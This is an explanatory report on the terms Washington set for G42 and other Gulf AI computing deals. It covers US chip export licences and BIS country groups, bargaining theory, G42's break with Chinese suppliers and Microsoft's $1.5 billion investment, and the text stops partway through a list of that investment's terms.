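# The terms Washington set on G42 and Gulf AI computing deals, and what they show about host countries' bargaining power

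## What is G42, and why did it need Washington's permission to buy AI chips?

G42 is an artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud computing company based in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It runs data centres, sells AI services to governments and businesses, and is leading construction of a 5-gigawatt data centre campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The processors in its data centres come from American designers, mainly Nvidia, and since 2023 US rules have required a government licence to ship the best of them to the UAE. Washington used that requirement to set terms, and G42 removed Chinese equipment, took Microsoft as a shareholder and accepted security controls. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for G42 and other named buyers, though G42's exemption expires in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company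 or wins a new approval. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada also host American AI data centres, but the Gulf deals are a rare case where much of a host country's bargaining with Washington has become public.

### G42 and its related companies

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the president. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes G42 as under his control. Negotiating with G42 is therefore hard to distinguish from negotiating with the Emirati state.

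Outside investors own part of G42. The American investment firm Silver Lake (2021) announced a "substantial investment" on undisclosed terms. G42 was then selling AI to hospitals, oil companies, airlines and city governments, and had just bought the data centre company Khazna and the IT firm Injazat. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Silver Lake's Egon Durban on the board, along with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment companies. G42 also built Jais, a leading Arabic-language AI model. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), an Associated Press story, reports that the company has faced allegations of spying through a mobile phone app and American worries that it was too close to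 the Chinese government.

Three other companies recur in the story:

- Core42 is G42's cloud business. G42 formed it in October 2023 by merging G42 Cloud, Inception and Injazat. Two years later Core42 (2025) opened a service that rents Nvidia processors to customers, who pay for what they use.
- Khazna builds data centres. G42 owns the majority, and Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025) names the other two shareholders.
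- MGX is an investment company that Abu Dhabi created in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. According to G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, it invests in data centres, semiconductors and AI models. By 2026 it had raised $49 billion for an AI fund, as Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports.

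So the same man chairs both the company that wants American chips and a fund with tens of billions of dollars to spend on AI.

### AI chips and why the Gulf cannot replace them

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of these calculations, so developers link thousands of chips together.

American firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design nearly all of the best AI chips. Nvidia's lead rests on software as much as on hardware. In 2007 it released tools that let programmers use its video game graphics processors for other calculations, and AI researchers have written their code around those tools ever since. A rival needs an equally good chip and must also persuade developers to switch. The chips are mostly manufactured outside the United States. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, South Korean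 firms supply much of the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

Even a wealthy state cannot quickly buy its way into this supply chain. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala invested in AMD and in 2009 created the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. But GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced production processes in 2018 and does not make processors of this class.

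China was the other possible supplier, since Huawei and several smaller firms there design AI chips, but Washington had made buying from them harder and riskier. In October 2023 it placed 13 Chinese entities, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, on its Entity List, a register of parties that need a licence to receive American goods. For those designers, the restriction also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A buyer that filled its data centres with Huawei equipment would also have risked losing its American supply. "We cannot work with both sides," G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023.

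The number of chips a host needs adds to its dependence. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that each gigawatt of capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with a 100-megawatt data centre, or 350,000 per gigawatt. A 5-gigawatt campus would therefore need about 1.75 million to 2.5 million chips. Newer models also soon overtake existing chips, so a host that wants to stay current has to keep buying.

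### Licences, BIS and the country groups

An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer, often with conditions attached. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on applications and enforces its decisions. Normally the exporter, such as Nvidia or Microsoft, applies to BIS, and the foreign customer waits for the decision.

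Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on how powerful it is. Since late 2023 BIS has used a score called total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold is 4,800, according to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, exceeds it with a score of 4,992, because it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (312 × 16). A chip with a score as low as 1,600 also counts if the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres reaches 5.92, which makes it harder to assemble the same power from many small, dense chips.

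The factory's location in Taiwan makes little difference, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a legal briefing on the 2023 rules, notes that BIS widened the rule's version for advanced chips when it widened the list of restricted countries.

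The other test is destination, for which BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 holds the most favoured, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Group B carries some ordinary privileges. The D groups mark particular concerns: D:1 national security, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A country can belong to several groups at once. Until July 2026 the UAE was in B, D:3 and D:4. Group B made some licence exemptions available, but the D listings ruled out others. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* gives the example of an exporter who could not use the usual exemption for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati trade fair.

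These country groups had nothing to do with AI until BIS used them in its chip controls. The first version, in October 2022, targeted China and Macau, to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, military AI and surveillance. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or a second favoured group, A:6. Akin describes the D:1 and D:4 additions as 24 countries where the Commerce Department had specific concerns about diversion, meaning that controlled chips, or the use of them, might pass to a party that US rules bar. The UAE was covered because of its missile listing. Israel had the same listing but was exempt because it was in A:6. The UAE's position therefore depended on a classification that Washington could change by amending a table, as it eventually did.

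The change had affected some buyers in the region earlier. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to seek licences for certain A100 and H100 sales to some Middle Eastern countries, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*. Nvidia did not name the countries.

The new rule was mild towards the UAE on paper. BIS would presume approval for destinations outside Macau and D:5, unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. But licences came slowly, and Washington's power to delay them mattered at least as much as its power to refuse them. Microsoft obtained some under President Biden, enough to bring in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a broader Biden scheme that would have rationed chips to much of the world, but the UAE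 gained little at first because BIS kept enforcing the licence requirement for the D groups. G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, waited until November 2025 for permission to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July 2026.

### Who does what in a hosted data centre

"Hosting" an AI data centre can mean several things because up to four parties are involved: the landowner and builder, the chip owner, the operator, and the customer who uses the computing power, perhaps from another country. In the UAE, these parties differ between projects.

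| Role | Microsoft's UAE data centres | Stargate UAE | Core42's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner and builder | Microsoft finances the facilities | G42, through Khazna | G42 group |
| Chip owner | Microsoft | Not named at launch; Nvidia supplies the chips | G42 group |
| Operator | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle | Core42 |
| Customer | Emirati public bodies, companies and consumers | Emirati government agencies and businesses | Organisations that rent chips by use |

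Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt campus and will cost about $30 billion. The partners' joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), sets out the division of work, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) also puts G42 at the head of the consortium. On the builder's side, Khazna has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

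Export law treats these roles differently. The July 2026 exemption depends on the "ultimate consignee and all end users", meaning who finally receives the chips and who uses them. A landlord who does neither doesn't need a licence, but also has no control over the chips. G42 wanted to own and run the chips as well as house them, so it needed approval in its own name. Microsoft, which owns the chips in its Emirati data centres, sought its own approval from the Commerce Department.

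### What each side wanted

Washington had two conflicting aims. It wanted to stop China from using advanced chips, whether by smuggling them or by renting computing time in a third country. It also wanted the Gulf to build on American technology before Chinese suppliers could offer an alternative. The Middle East Institute memo, which favours the sales, presents Gulf capacity as a way for the United States to outbuild China. The Trump administration added a commercial demand. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its promises to invest in the United States.

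Abu Dhabi wanted income and international standing that would outlast oil. The UAE Embassy (2024) in Washington described the national strategy as a move from oil and gas to data and "compute", the processing capacity that AI chips supply. With enough compute, G42 could hope to train its own leading models and sell capacity to other countries. Observers also speculated that Gulf governments bought into American AI partly to keep Washington committed to their defence once oil mattered less.

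The Gulf offered American companies customers, capital and fast construction. Nvidia had sales to protect, since China and the other destinations under the 2023 curbs had brought in about a quarter of its data centre revenue (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft says that 59.4 percent of people in the UAE use generative AI, the highest share in any country, and that it has difficulty keeping pace with demand there. OpenAI made Stargate UAE the first project in its programme to build infrastructure with foreign governments, and by November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining its next financing round, of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Before the war with Iran, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE and two years in the United States, a modest advantage that the war has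 probably erased.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- August 2023: Nvidia discloses a licence requirement for some chip sales to the Middle East.
- October 2023: G42 forms Core42.
- 17 November 2023: The BIS rule extending chip controls to Country Group D:4, and so to the UAE, takes effect.
- December 2023: Peng Xiao says that G42 cannot work with both the United States and China.
- March 2024: Abu Dhabi creates MGX.
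- 16 April 2024: Microsoft and G42 announce Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment.
- September 2024: The United States designates the UAE a Major Defense Partner.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces the withdrawal of the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule.
- 15 May 2025: The two presidents unveil the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus.
- 22 May 2025: G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announce Stargate UAE.
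- September 2025: The Commerce Department licenses Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100 chips.
- 19 November 2025: The Commerce Department authorises G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each.
- February 2026: The war between Iran and the United States and Israel begins.
- March 2026: Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain.
- 10 July 2026: BIS moves the UAE to Country Group A:5 and lifts chip licence requirements for named buyers.
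- 11 September 2026: Reuters reports that the UAE is revising the campus plan to spread and protect its data centres.
- November 2026: Reports emerge of new OpenAI agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, funds and energy companies.
- 8 December 2026: News outlets report the completion of the campus's first two buildings.

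## How can the terms of a deal show who had more leverage?

Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more if there were no deal. Outsiders can see only the terms, such as G42's removal of Chinese equipment, and must infer leverage from them. This requires some theory of how two parties split a gain. It also requires care, because a party may accept a term out of weakness, in fair exchange for something else, or because it already planned to do so.

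### How a better fallback changes the split

The standard model of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on the shares. In a reasonable settlement, no other available settlement should be better for both, and two people in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should also leave the settlement unchanged. Nash proved that only the settlement with the largest possible product of the two gains meets these conditions. If the parties can pay each other money, each gains the same amount compared with having no deal.

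Nash set the no-deal outcome at zero for both sides. Later economists wrote it out explicitly and added a weight for unequal bargaining strength. Call the total value of the deal, or joint gain, S. Call the parties' outside options, meaning what each would have if the talks failed, d1 and d2, and let a, between 0 and 1, be the first party's weight. If that party's share is x, the settlement maximises (x − d1) to the power a, multiplied by (S − x − d2) to the power 1 − a. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives:

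x = d1 + a(S − d1 − d2)

Each side gets what it could have had anyway, and the two divide the remainder according to their weights.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal between a host and Washington is worth 100 in total. Without it, the host would have 10 and Washington 40, so the deal adds 50. If they have equal bargaining weights, they split that gain equally, and the host gets 10 + 25 = 35 and Washington 65. Now suppose another supplier raises the host's outside option to 30. The deal then adds only 30, but the host gets 30 + 15 = 45, even if it never buys from the other supplier.

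But a host would also get 45 if its outside option stayed at 10 and Washington's fell from 40 to 20, or if both outside options stayed the same and the host's weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Someone who sees only the final split cannot tell these cases apart. Inferring leverage from a deal's terms therefore requires separate evidence about what each side could have done without a deal.

The weight partly reflects impatience. Wagner (1988) points out in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* that the party that needs a deal less may still be in more of a hurry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. A company facing that loss has reason to make concessions to a host that can connect it quickly. A host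 with finished buildings and no chips is also in a hurry.

Washington can make a host's alternatives worse during the talks, which fits poorly with Nash's further assumption that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

### Dependence and chokepoints

The political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) reached a similar idea in *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter of a book first published in 1977. When two countries depend on each other unequally, they argue, the less dependent one has a source of power because a break would hurt it less. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a disruption hurts before a country changes its policies, from vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts afterwards. Two countries might each import 35 percent of their oil and feel a price rise equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic energy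 at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable and, in Nash's terms, has the worse outside option.

Their example of the grain trade resembles the chip trade in some ways. Soviet purchases between 1972 and 1975 pushed up American grain prices, so both countries were sensitive. But if the trade had stopped, the United States could have stored its grain, sold it more cheaply at home or given more food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. A seller with other uses for its goods can hold out longer, and in 2026 sellers of AI computing had plenty of other customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in rental prices for Nvidia's H100, by then an old chip. Abu Dhabi had few other suppliers, so it was less able to wait.

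Keohane and Nye treat unequal dependence as only a first approximation of who will win. The weaker state may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more, as North Vietnam was, or its government may be more united than the stronger state's.

Wagner makes the more basic objection that unequal dependence affects how the parties split an economic gain but doesn't by itself also win the stronger side a political concession. The parties will agree to a concession only if the side receiving it gains more than the side making it loses. Suppose the host that gets 35 would lose 5 by removing Chinese equipment, and Washington would gain 20. The total value of the deal rises by 15, to 115, and the host ends up with 42.5 after subtracting its loss. The host comes out ahead because Washington gives it better terms elsewhere in return. If the host would lose 20 and Washington would gain only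 5, the two would leave the removal out of the deal, however dependent the host was. A concession is therefore weak evidence of leverage until one knows what the other side gave in return.

Outside options are fixed in this argument, but a government that controls a supply chain can change them. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that many global networks run through a few heavily connected hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

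A state needs the right domestic institutions, as well as a central position in a network, to gain leverage from it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor users of international financial messaging (the "panopticon" effect) and block them (the "chokepoint" effect). On the internet, Washington could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to make companies cut other states off. For AI chips, it has such an institution in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can use the chokepoint by refusing a licence, while a licence condition that makes a buyer report on its customers would work like the panopticon.

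Washington may also have leverage through the American companies that run data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent by number and 48 percent by investment value. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. US law can apply to an American operator even after the chips have arrived, when an export licence gives Washington less leverage. Richardson and colleagues suggest that this may be Washington's most far-reaching means of influence after chip controls.

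Washington has also used its power over AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, as did Americans, which shows that cutting off access can also harm the country that does it. Doing so repeatedly also gives customers a reason to look for other suppliers, which would slowly improve their outside options.

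### Does the host gain once the data centre exists?

The best-known argument for the host's strength is that its leverage grows after a foreign company has invested. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) recounts how the economist Raymond Vernon applied this argument to natural resources in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before it invests, a mining company can choose among countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't take it away. The host then raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the mine, and the original bargain "obsolesces".

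The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s fits this account, though even then some companies protected themselves. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two American copper companies that Chile nationalised. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing.

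Outside mining and oil, the pattern is much weaker. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Where technology kept changing and production was integrated across borders, companies lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it. According to Eden and colleagues, this is because a host that wants a company's next product has to stay on good terms with that company.

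AI chips fit Kobrin's exception closely. According to Fortune (2026), the large cloud companies write off their AI hardware over five or six years, while steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45. Suppose that value falls evenly, over five years for chips and 40 for a mill. If a host country waited three years before demanding better terms, the chips on its territory would retain 40 percent of their original value, while a mill would retain 92.5 percent.

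Estimates of how long chips last differ. The investor Michael Burry puts their economic life at two to three years, according to the National Law Review, while Nvidia defends a figure of four to six. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains how a working chip can become worthless. If a site has a fixed power supply and newer chips earn several times as much from each kilowatt, running the old ones wastes electricity. But according to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. The 2026 rise in H100 rental prices also suggests that old chips keep their value while computing power is scarce. A host country's hold over installed chips may therefore last longer than Burry's estimate implies, but it would still be short compared with its hold over a mine. The chips also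 need software updates and replacement parts from abroad, and a host that seized them could expect to lose access to both.

The host has a stronger hold on the long-lasting parts of a data centre, namely the land, the buildings and above all the grid connection. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if much of America's AI industry comes to rely on foreign sites, the host states may gain leverage that is hard to undo because moving would be expensive. Brookings describes this as a future risk, and thinks AI data centres are unlikely ever to become as concentrated as advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan. Even so, at the rate the Carnegie Endowment estimates for the cost of delay, a year without a 1-gigawatt site would cost its users more than $5 billion.

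Vernon's argument also assumes that foreign companies made the investment. It applies to Microsoft, which pays for its own data centres in the UAE. But G42's group builds the Stargate UAE site and owns the chips in Core42's cloud. In such projects, the host's side has sunk its own money into buildings that are worth much less without further American chips, so Washington's leverage could grow as construction advances.

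### Five questions to ask about each term

These theories suggest what to look for in a deal. The later sections put five questions to each important term:

1. Who paid for it? The cost can be money, lost sales or lost control, less whatever the other side gave in return. G42's removal of Chinese equipment looks like a plain loss until one asks what Microsoft's $1.5 billion and better access to chips were worth to it.

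2. Did that side want it anyway? A party that would have done the same thing without a deal has given up little. Abu Dhabi had already set up MGX to invest in AI, so a later promise to invest in American AI may have cost it less than the headline sum. What a party did before the talks is usually better evidence here than what it said during them.

3. Did anyone enforce it? It is cheap to make a promise that nobody checks. By holding up chip approvals in 2025 while it pressed the UAE over its investment promises, the Commerce Department showed that it could make non-performance expensive.

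4. Who can withdraw later, and at what cost? Washington can bring back a licence requirement by amending a rule. G42 would have to find another supplier and rebuild its systems to reverse its break with China. It also matters who benefits if nobody acts. G42's exemption lapses in April 2027 if nothing changes, so delay favours Washington.

5. Did the term tighten or loosen over time? Eden and colleagues cite research on India that separates success in one negotiation from the trend over several, since different things may explain each. Washington's July 2026 decision loosened the UAE's terms. That could reflect a stronger host, but also new priorities in Washington, or a host that had already done most of what Washington asked.

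The clearest sign of American leverage would be a burdensome term that the host did not want, that Washington enforced and that only Washington could reverse. A sign of host leverage would be Washington giving up a control that it had wanted to keep and could not easily restore.

### What can mislead

Much of the bargaining over Gulf chips has become public, but some details have not, such as the size of the first batch of chips to reach G42. The undisclosed terms probably tend to be concessions, because governments like to announce what they won and keep quiet about what they gave up, so a published list of terms can make both sides look more successful than they were.

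Some conditions serve both sides. G42 has its own reasons to protect expensive chips from theft, and any company that trains models wants to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If both parties would have chosen a security measure anyway, it adds to the joint gain and is weak evidence of who had more leverage. These shared conditions are hard to identify because a host has a strong incentive to claim that it wanted a condition it actually resisted.

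Nash's formula also assumes that each side has a single set of interests, but negotiators may have their own. Eden and colleagues note that corruption can influence the concessions and tax incentives that a government grants to investors. Lawful interests can matter too. Sheikh Tahnoon has roles in both the government and G42, so a term could suit the company better than the country. Nvidia gains from a sale whatever its effect on American security. A generous term might therefore reflect what a negotiator or company stood to gain, and have little to do with either country's outside option.

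When the two governments negotiate over chips, they usually also bargain over defence, investment and relations with China. A host might accept harsh chip terms in return for help with its defence, and that link might not appear in any published document. Anyone who looked only at the chip terms would then underestimate the host's leverage.

Finally, one country is weak evidence for a general rule. The November 2025 approvals gave G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain the same limit on the same day. This hints that Washington set the limit as a matter of policy, with little regard to either buyer's strength, a possibility the Emirati case alone would not reveal. Hosts also compete with one another, which a two-party formula leaves out, and Wagner warns that adding more parties makes unequal dependence an even poorer guide to the result. The UAE is also an unusual host, because few governments have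 as much money to invest, and because it was still waiting for licences when Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada already belonged to Washington's most favoured export group.

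## What did G42 give up to win Microsoft's investment?

G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and its shares in Chinese companies, and it let Microsoft police how it used American technology. In return it received $1.5 billion, which its executives say they had not been looking for, and a better chance of buying advanced chips, though no promise of them. G42 says it had sold the shares and begun removing the Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested. It did not get permission to buy top chips in its own name until November 2025.

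### Why American officials distrusted G42

Several of G42's businesses had Chinese partners. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company under American sanctions, supplied G42's technology infrastructure. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, G42 worked with the gene-sequencing company BGI on virus detection during the pandemic, and the two teamed up again in March 2023 on a programme to sequence Emiratis' DNA. The Pentagon had blacklisted BGI as a Chinese military company in 2021.

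G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, worried officials too. He had given up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship and earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that hired former spies. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the CIA had produced a classified report on him (cited in Fortune, 2023). The Decoder, drawing on the same investigation, says the main fear was that American technology would reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42.

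A more serious allegation became public only in October 2025. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the Financial Times reported that month that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached China's military through Huawei. The technology reportedly included software that extended the range of air-to-air missiles by optimising their flight. The report relies on anonymous sources, who did not make clear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. If the report is right, it helps explain why the White House pressed G42 so hard in 2023, when the public complaints were about servers and gene sequencing.

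Abu Dhabi also knew that its ties to China could keep it from getting American technology. In 2021 US officials revealed that China was building what they believed was a military facility at an Abu Dhabi port, near an air base that American forces use. The Washington Institute says the discovery helped derail talks on selling F-35 fighters to the UAE.

### The understanding with the Commerce Department

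White House officials raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023. The company also held talks with BIS and reached an understanding that year, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the transport journal AJOT. People familiar with the talks said that G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. Neither side published the terms, so the agreement is known publicly only through unnamed sources.

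The reports do not specify the punishment, but a member of Congress soon proposed one publicly. In a letter dated 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. He asked her to explain by 2 February why she had left off any of them. Listing would have threatened G42's supply of American goods generally, not just AI chips, and Gallagher noted that G42 had extensive dealings with Microsoft and Dell.

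The Washington Institute thinks that going after the whole of G42 was a "nonstarter" because the company was so important to the UAE's AI plans and so close to the country's rulers. But Washington had an easier threat once the chip rule took effect in November 2023. It could hurt G42 by leaving licence applications unanswered, without publicly accusing a company chaired by a partner country's national security adviser.

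G42 "categorically" denied having connections to the Chinese government and its military-industrial complex. It also said its commercial strategy since 2022 had been to align with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with the March 2023 agreement with BGI and with Xiao's explanation in December 2023, reported by Fortune (2023), that "for better or worse" the company had to make a choice. In February 2024, G42 said it was accepting US constraints in order to work with American companies, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in Emirati AI firm G42*. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, also attributed the choice to Washington, saying in remarks published by Egypt Independent that the United States "does not shy away" from telling others to choose sides on this technology.

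G42 had commercial reasons to prefer American technology. It was already a large customer of Cerebras, a Californian chip company, and a partner of OpenAI. But it probably wanted to keep its Chinese partners too, and Washington insisted that it give them up.

### The Chinese shares moved to a sister company

G42's investment arm, 42XFund, held stakes in several Chinese technology companies. According to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a senior G42 representative said the company had "willingly" sold its holdings in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. ByteDance owns TikTok, and xFusion and Honor were both once part of Huawei. According to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (February 2024), Xiao said G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no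 longer needed any physical presence in China. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher welcomed the news.

The assets stayed with companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. In July, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of the former 42XFund, including stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon and controlled by his private firm, Royal Group, which is also G42's parent company. A G42 spokesman referred questions to the fund, which did not respond.

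CSIS calls this "more of a reorganization than true divestment", which seems fair. G42 may still have kept to the understanding, since Bloomberg's sources were not clear about what it had promised to do with the assets. The transfer to Lunate removes the worry that G42 itself would have a financial interest in a Chinese partner's success, but not the worry that G42's chairman would.

The concession was also small. The Washington Institute cites an estimate of $100 million for the ByteDance stake, about 1 percent of the fund, which CSIS puts at $10 billion. If Lunate paid a fair price for the shares, G42 lost no money by handing them over. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, repeats the criticism but cites the 2024 Bloomberg story, so it adds no new evidence on this point.

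### The Huawei equipment

Removing its Chinese hardware cost G42 more and is harder to dismiss as a concession. In December 2023 G42 said it would switch to American suppliers, and by February 2024 it had begun what Reuters calls the "lengthy task" of removing Chinese hardware. In April the New York Times reported that G42 had agreed in the Microsoft deal to strip Chinese equipment from its operations and stop using Huawei telecoms gear.

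None of these accounts gives a deadline or a completion date. The work was evidently unfinished in late June 2024, when Tarun Chhabra, the White House National Security Council's senior director for technology, still spoke of G42 "working very closely with Huawei" and said that the transition would take time. In October, Microsoft officials told the visiting CSIS researchers that their staff had seen Huawei equipment being stripped out and discarded. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), written in July, says that G42 was building its data centres with Huawei equipment until two years earlier. That fits a changeover in mid-2024 but doesn't establish when the removal was finished.

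G42 told CSIS that it was scrapping $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, from Huawei and others, but one of its representatives admitted that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value. The figure is therefore probably closer to what G42 paid for the equipment than to what it lost by scrapping it. The equipment's age is not public, but if it was on average three years into a five-year life, for example, 40 percent of its value would have remained, and G42 would have lost $680 million to $800 million. The published figure also leaves out the cost of having to buy replacements early.

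The evidence of removal comes mostly from parties with a stake in the deal. Microsoft's staff saw some of the work, but Microsoft needed Washington to believe that G42 had changed. G42 also hired an outside auditor to check its compliance with the terms. Some American officials worried that the large sum G42 was paying created a conflict of interest, according to a July 2024 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Companies normally pay their own auditors, but in this case the findings were not public either. The CSIS researchers toured one 21-megawatt data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft, but they could not verify G42's wider security claims, and the UAE government had paid some of the group's members' travel costs.

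G42 very likely removed a large amount of Chinese equipment, but there is no proof that it removed all of it. CSIS found it odd that Beijing had not publicly complained, given that it had retaliated in similar cases elsewhere, and raised the possibility of a quiet agreement between China and the UAE. Beijing's silence is weak evidence of such an agreement, because China may simply have preferred to keep its other business in the Emirates. Non-oil trade between the two countries reached $82 billion in 2023, by the UAE's own estimate.

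Later reporting on Huawei mostly concerns an earlier period or other companies. The missile story appeared in 2025 but describes intelligence from 2022, so it is not evidence that G42 broke its later promises. The state-owned telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei, and in February 2024 the two signed a new memorandum covering data centres and other infrastructure. At the time of the CSIS study, e& was also listed as owning 40 percent of Khazna, G42's data centre builder, but other investors have since replaced it. Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024, and a Microsoft representative complained that Huawei was exploiting Washington's slow chip approvals "to the extreme".

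The UAE conceded G42's break with China but kept its options open elsewhere, and Emirati officials did not hide this. One told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology, in an "isolated part of our economy". A government strategist called complete decoupling from China "anathema".

### What Microsoft's $1.5 billion bought

Microsoft and G42 announced the investment on 15 April 2024 (16 April in Abu Dhabi), after about a year of talks that involved both governments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that Washington had given it "strong encouragement" to proceed. Microsoft published the main commercial terms:

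- Microsoft would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42.
- Smith would join G42's board.
- G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and sell AI products through it.
- The two companies would support a $1 billion fund to train software developers in the UAE and the wider region.

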